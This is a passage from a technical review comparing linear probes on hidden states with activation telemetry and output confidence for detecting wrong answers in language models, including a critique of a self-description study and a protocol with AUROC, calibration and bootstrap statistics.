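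The only measurements taken directly from the residual stream had gone through principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Including them made the results worse. The full hidden states may still have contained the information, because keeping only the largest components could discard most of what a probe needs. In GPT-2, Carmichael found that the ten largest components captured only 3.7% of the probe's direction.

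The post doesn't describe a supervised linear probe on full hidden states. Without one, it's unclear whether the cache and attention measurements picked up information that such a probe would have missed, or only information that PCA had removed.

### Words that models use about themselves

The visible text may also describe the model's own processing. Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, asked whether such descriptions match activation statistics. Dadfar had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model write 1,000 numbered observations, called "pulls", about what happens when it processes the question "what are you?" The prompt invited it to invent words for what it found.

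Dadfar then counted families of words in each run and compared the counts with statistics of the hidden states at layer 5. In 50 runs, words such as "loop" and "recursive" were more common when the hidden-state norm had a higher autocorrelation from one token to the next (r = 0.44, p = 0.002). In another 70 pairs of runs, one with steering and one without, an increase in words such as "shimmer" correlated with an increase in the variability of the norm (r = 0.36, p = 0.002).

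These are moderate correlations from small samples. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for 19% of the variation between runs, and with 50 runs its 95% confidence interval is about 0.18 to 0.64. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.36, so a few unusual runs may have slightly raised the 0.44 correlation.

As a control, the model wrote 25 descriptive texts on topics such as roller coasters and knitting. These contained nine times as many "loop" words, but the correlation with autocorrelation was only 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the match is specific to self-examination. The control is compatible with this conclusion but doesn't establish it, because with only 25 texts the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.35 to 0.44, and the difference between the two correlations has a p-value of about 0.10.

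Length is another possible explanation. Longer runs contain more words of every kind, and the length of a run may also affect its autocorrelation. Dadfar chose not to control for length, on the grounds that deeper self-examination produces longer text. But the word "pull", which merely labels the numbered observations, had a correlation of 0.40 with autocorrelation, almost as high as "loop". If "loop" words and autocorrelation each had a correlation of 0.6 with length, the partial correlation between them would be only

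$$\frac{0.44 - 0.6 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.6^2} \approx 0.13$$

The descriptive texts don't rule this out, even though they were longer on average. The relevant test is whether longer texts within the same condition had higher autocorrelation.

Multiple testing further weakens the evidence. Dadfar corrected for nine tests, and all nine remained significant. But Dadfar did not preregister the word families or their pairings with statistics, and the nine tests exclude some pairings that Dadfar tried and rejected. Five word families and six statistics allow 30 pairings for Llama alone. A strict correction for all 30 would require a p-value below about 0.0017, so the reported 0.002 is borderline. Among 50 tests with ordinary control words such as "the" and "system", 16 had p-values below 0.05, when chance would produce two or three. Most of those 16 involved a statistic that grows with length.

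The results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model are stronger. Use of words such as "mirror" and "reflect" correlated at 0.62 with slow oscillations in the norm, and at 0.60 after dividing by the number of tokens. In descriptive texts, the correlation was −0.09. The difference is hard to attribute to chance, although it comes from one model and 50 runs of self-examination.

Even a reliable correlation could arise without the model observing itself. A model computes its activations from the text it has already written, so repetition in that text may lead to both repeated words and repeated patterns in the norm. The subject of the text can also affect the norm. Words such as "surge" were associated with a higher maximum norm during self-examination (r = 0.44), but the association was at least as strong in descriptive texts about ocean waves and financial markets (r = 0.60). Running the model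 on the same transcript without asking it to examine itself, as Ferrara did with steered answers, would help separate the effect of the words from that of the task.

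## How to design a fair comparison of the two

Published comparisons of probes and telemetry often give one method an advantage, such as more tokens to read or a better-suited classifier. The protocol below tries to remove these advantages. It combines practices from several studies, none of which used all of them. It uses wrong answers as the state to detect, but any state with a checkable label would work.

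### One set of answers

A fair comparison starts with one open-weight model, which writes its own answers to several thousand questions. Every detector then scores the same answers, and its scores are checked against the same labels, as in Liu and colleagues' study.

The labels should be checked before any detector is trained. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested probes on a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers to GSM8K problems counted as correct. When the limit was 448, 94.2% of the answers that Kirin's software could read were correct. Many of the errors at the lower limit were answers that had been cut off, and a detector trained on them might mostly have learned to spot long solutions. Unfinished answers should therefore be excluded. Refusals need their own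 label because they are easy to detect and can make up much of the "wrong" class.

All detectors should also use the same span of text. Kirin first used everything up to the line where the model gave its final answer, in order to predict success before the answer. On one set of logic questions, 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking a stated conclusion instead of predicting success.

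The next step is to split the data by question, keeping questions about the same person or topic in the same split. A workable division is 5,000 questions for training, 1,000 for choosing the layer, penalty and thresholds, and a test set with at least 500 wrong and 500 right answers. Before running their experiments, Sadeghi and Becker wrote down the rules for judging a probe against the entropy of the first answer token. This makes it harder to pick the most flattering comparison afterwards.

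### A ladder of detectors

The protocol scores six kinds of detector:

| Detector | What it receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The question and the answer | How much of the label is visible without the model's internals? |
| Output confidence | Output entropy, top probability and margin | How far do the logits alone get? |
| Telemetry | Output confidence plus a fixed list of norms, attention entropies and changes across layers | Do internal measurements improve on output confidence? |
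| Linear probe | The full hidden state | Does a learned direction beat fixed measurements? |
| Both together | Telemetry and the hidden state | Does telemetry add anything to the probe, or the probe to telemetry? |
| Small neural network | Each of these feature sets in turn | Was the linear classifier the limit? |

The first five should use the same kind of classifier (logistic regression), the same labelled answers and the same range of penalties. The probe and the telemetry should also cover the same tokens, so if the telemetry averages over the whole answer, the probe should too.

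A weak text baseline makes other methods look better. In Kirin's first test, a probe on the opening 48 tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758, while a TF-IDF classifier on the prompt and the same tokens had 0.641. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.770 from the text alone, so the probe's lead over TF-IDF did not show that the hidden states held much more than the text.

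A fine-tuned text model and TF-IDF are both worth running as baselines, because the more powerful method isn't always the better baseline. When Liu and colleagues included a passage in the prompt, both scored about 0.90 on familiar datasets. On TriviaQA, the fine-tuned model fell to 0.637, while TF-IDF with logistic regression fell only to 0.807.

Length is another simple baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests prompt length on its own. It also uses linear regression to remove the part of each hidden-state coordinate that prompt length predicts, then trains a second probe on what remains.

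*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measures output confidence by average token entropy, agreement with three extra answers, and the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. Generating the extra answers takes more compute than a single forward pass, so agreement belongs in a separate comparison.

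The combined detector is easy to build incorrectly. Kirin originally used PCA to compress 24,576 hidden-state coordinates together with a handful of simple telemetry features. In one dataset, the telemetry kept only 0.011% of the weight, so the combined detector was effectively the probe alone. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the telemetry afterwards avoids this problem.

Another approach is to enter all the signals in one regression and divide the explained variance among them. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) does this with two probes, an average log-probability, an entropy and a fifth predictor. This describes how the signals overlap, but only a test on new questions shows whether adding telemetry improves predictions.

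The neural networks may not help much. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), replacing a linear truth probe with networks of three sizes changed the average AUROC by −0.001 to −0.004, even with a million labels. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) found a similar result for telemetry based on attention entropy. Including them in the comparison is still useful, because a linear probe can miss a change of scale that a nonlinear one would detect.

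### Fewer labels and unfamiliar questions

A fair comparison trains every detector on the same sets of 50, 500 and 5,000 labeled examples. Telemetry might do better than a probe with 50 labels and worse with 5,000, since a probe has thousands of weights to learn. The number of labels may have only a small effect, though. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes on six models, and their AUROCs were 0.813 to 0.894 with 90 labels and 0.894 to 0.957 with 900.

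With only 50 labels, the results can depend on which examples happen to be drawn, so the set should be redrawn several times. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses ten random draws for its smallest sets.

A probe can score consistently across runs and still have too little training data. Carmichael trained probes to predict per-token loss in a small Qwen model whose hidden states have 896 coordinates. With fewer than about 400,000 training tokens, the runs agreed closely but all scored far too low. The signal appeared only with about 540,000 tokens. If a probe's score is still rising at 5,000 labels, the comparison hasn't measured the best score the probe can reach.

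*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) shows how to test whether adding a method to existing ones improves results at each training size. It compared a toolkit of probing methods with and without probes based on sparse autoencoders, at 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. Adding those probes did not improve results on average.

Each detector should then be tested on at least two shifted datasets. One could change the source of the questions but keep the format, as when Liu and colleagues moved from questions that combine several facts to other collections of factual questions. The other could change the format, as when *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* trained probes on numeric problems and tested them on the same kind of arithmetic in words. All settings must be chosen using the original validation data, since a real user wouldn't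 have labels for the shifted questions.

### Three measures that can disagree

AUROC measures ranking, but a user may also care about calibration and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. This detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a detector catches when it flags, say, 1% of right ones. A detector is calibrated if, among answers it gives a 30% chance of being wrong, about 30% are wrong, and likewise for other probabilities.

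One hypothetical detector, A, scores 30% of wrong answers above every right answer and ranks all other answers at random. Another, B, gives wrong answers moderately higher scores on average, and its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width.

| Detector | AUROC | Errors caught at 1% false alarms | Errors caught at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 31% | 44% |
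| B | 0.80 | 13% | 64% |

B has the better AUROC, but A is far better for someone who can tolerate few false alarms. Suppose B is calibrated and someone halves all its probabilities. The ranking stays the same, so B's row in the table doesn't change. But when B now gives an answer a 40% chance of being wrong, the true chance is 80%.

In practice, AUROC and recall can improve by different amounts. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, doubling the positive examples with synthetic ones raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by only 0.026, but raised recall, the share of positives caught, by 0.104.

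The threshold should come from the original validation data and stay fixed on the shifted sets. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, one linear probe with a moving average flagged 1.0% of ordinary short prompts and 13.6% of ordinary long ones at the same threshold. Resetting the threshold on each dataset would have hidden this difference. Estimating a 1% false-positive rate also takes many right answers. With 500, the estimate depends on only five of them, so a rate of 5% or 10% is more practical for a small test.

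The comparison can measure calibration by sorting the answers into ten groups by predicted probability of error and comparing each group's average prediction with the share of its answers that are wrong. Liu and colleagues calibrate their detector with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities on validation data.

This can still fail after a shift, because the probabilities depend on how common errors were in the calibration data. Without a passage, Liu and colleagues' model got 70.6% of the familiar test questions wrong but only 29.2% of the TriviaQA questions. A detector calibrated on the familiar questions would therefore tend to overestimate the chance of an error on TriviaQA.

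### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a test set has $m$ wrong answers and $n$ right ones, and a detector's AUROC is $A$. A common approximation for its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (n-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{mn}}$$

At an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.014 with 500 right and 500 wrong answers, and 0.045 with 50 of each. Extra right answers barely make up for a shortage of wrong ones. With 950 right and 50 wrong, the standard error is still 0.038.

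If two detectors' errors were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be $\sqrt{2} \times 0.014 = 0.020$ in the larger test. A gap of 0.02 could then easily be chance. But when both detectors score the same answers, their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between the AUROCs is 0.8, the standard error of the gap is

$$0.014 \times \sqrt{2 \times (1 - 0.8)} \approx 0.009$$

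and a gap of 0.02 is more than two standard errors from zero. With 50 answers of each kind, the same correlation gives 0.028, so the gap could still be chance.

The paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without assuming a correlation. Each repetition draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. It then computes both detectors' AUROCs from their scores on those questions and subtracts one from the other. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval. Kirin resamples questions instead of answers because several answers to the same question aren't independent.

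Liu and colleagues' results show how much pairing helps. On Natural Questions without a passage, their combined detector beat hidden states alone by 0.021. Treating the two scores as independent would give a margin of about ±0.035 by the formula above, so the interval would include zero. Their paired interval runs from 0.011 to 0.032, which excludes zero.

The bootstrap doesn't account for random variation in training. Kirin's code didn't specify how to break ties when dividing questions for cross-validation. Across 31 random ways of breaking them, the improvement from adding hidden states to a baseline ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and its confidence interval excluded zero in only 16. Repeating the training with different draws and seeds would show which results are this fragile.

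Comparing the two methods at three label counts on three test sets gives nine chances to find a difference by chance alone. Researchers should either choose one main comparison in advance or correct for all nine.

To claim that the two methods tie, the whole interval for the difference between them must lie within a margin set beforehand, such as 0.02. An interval that includes zero isn't enough by itself. Carmichael used a test of this kind to conclude that linear and nonlinear probes were equivalent, with a margin of 0.03 in partial correlation.

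### What each readout costs

Output confidence takes the least compute of any readout, and it is the only one available to someone who can see only the logits. It can rank answers without labels, but calibrating it requires some labeled answers.

Storage depends mainly on how many tokens and layers a researcher keeps. At two bytes per number, a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates takes 8 kilobytes. Keeping the hidden state of one token at one layer for each of 5,000 answers takes 41 megabytes. Keeping all 33 hidden states for each of 200 tokens per answer raises this to about 270 gigabytes. Keeping 100 telemetry measurements per answer takes one megabyte for all 5,000 answers. *TriLens* (2026), a hallucination detector, uses 84 to 126 entropies per answer, depending on the model.

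*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* recommends storing activations on disk for probes that read a single layer, because researchers can then try new probe designs without running the model again. With telemetry, researchers must run the model again to compute a new statistic unless they also stored the activations.

A new model usually needs a new probe because its hidden states have different coordinates, but a map between models can reduce the work. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between pairs of models on unlabelled neutral text and used it to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.96, the transferred one would have 0.87 to 0.92.

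Telemetry also needs adjusting for a new model. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average within-class variance of a coordinate was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A norm threshold set for one model would be meaningless in the other.

### What different results would mean

| Result | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Text only matches the rest | The label is visible in the text, or follows patterns in the dataset | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
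| Output confidence matches telemetry and the probe | The internal readouts add little for this label | Look separately at confident errors |
| Both together matches the probe and beats telemetry | Telemetry duplicates part of what the probe finds | Use the probe alone if labels are available |
| Both together beats each alone | Each readout has information the other lacks | Find which measurements help |
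| Telemetry wins with 50 labels, the probe with 5,000 | The probe needs more data to learn its direction | Estimate the cost of labelling |
| Telemetry beats the linear probe, but a neural network on hidden states catches up | The hidden state contains the signal in a nonlinear form | Test the norm alone |
| Telemetry wins only after a shift | The probe relied on something specific to its training data | Train a new probe on the shifted data |
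| Both fail | The signal may be absent, or the test may be unable to find it | Run a positive control |

Kirin used the check in the first row. On a second set of logic questions, token confidence and simple facts about each question predicted success about as well as the hidden states. But when given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher in 74% of pairs, compared with 52% for the simpler features, so it was detecting more than question difficulty. A TF-IDF classifier did as well on these pairs, however, so the extra signal was also in the text.

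If telemetry outperforms the probe only after a shift, the new probe helps explain why. If the new probe works, that would mean only the old direction had stopped working, as in Jayabahu's queue-length game. If it fails, that would suggest that the model represents the state differently on the new questions or that telemetry is detecting something else, such as answer length.

When both methods fail, a positive control can show whether the test works. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models whether someone had altered their activations, and the models' reports had a pooled AUROC of about 0.5007. To rule out a fault in the test, Ferrara ran the same procedure on a model trained to report such changes, and its AUROC was about 1.0.

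For wrong answers, the control could be an easy label, such as which dataset a question came from. If the detectors find that label but miss the errors, the software probably works. Other possible causes of the failure include noisy labels, too few errors and an unsuitable layer or token. Kirin required at least 30 wrong answers in the test data. Its first pre-answer GSM8K test had only 21, so it ran a larger one.
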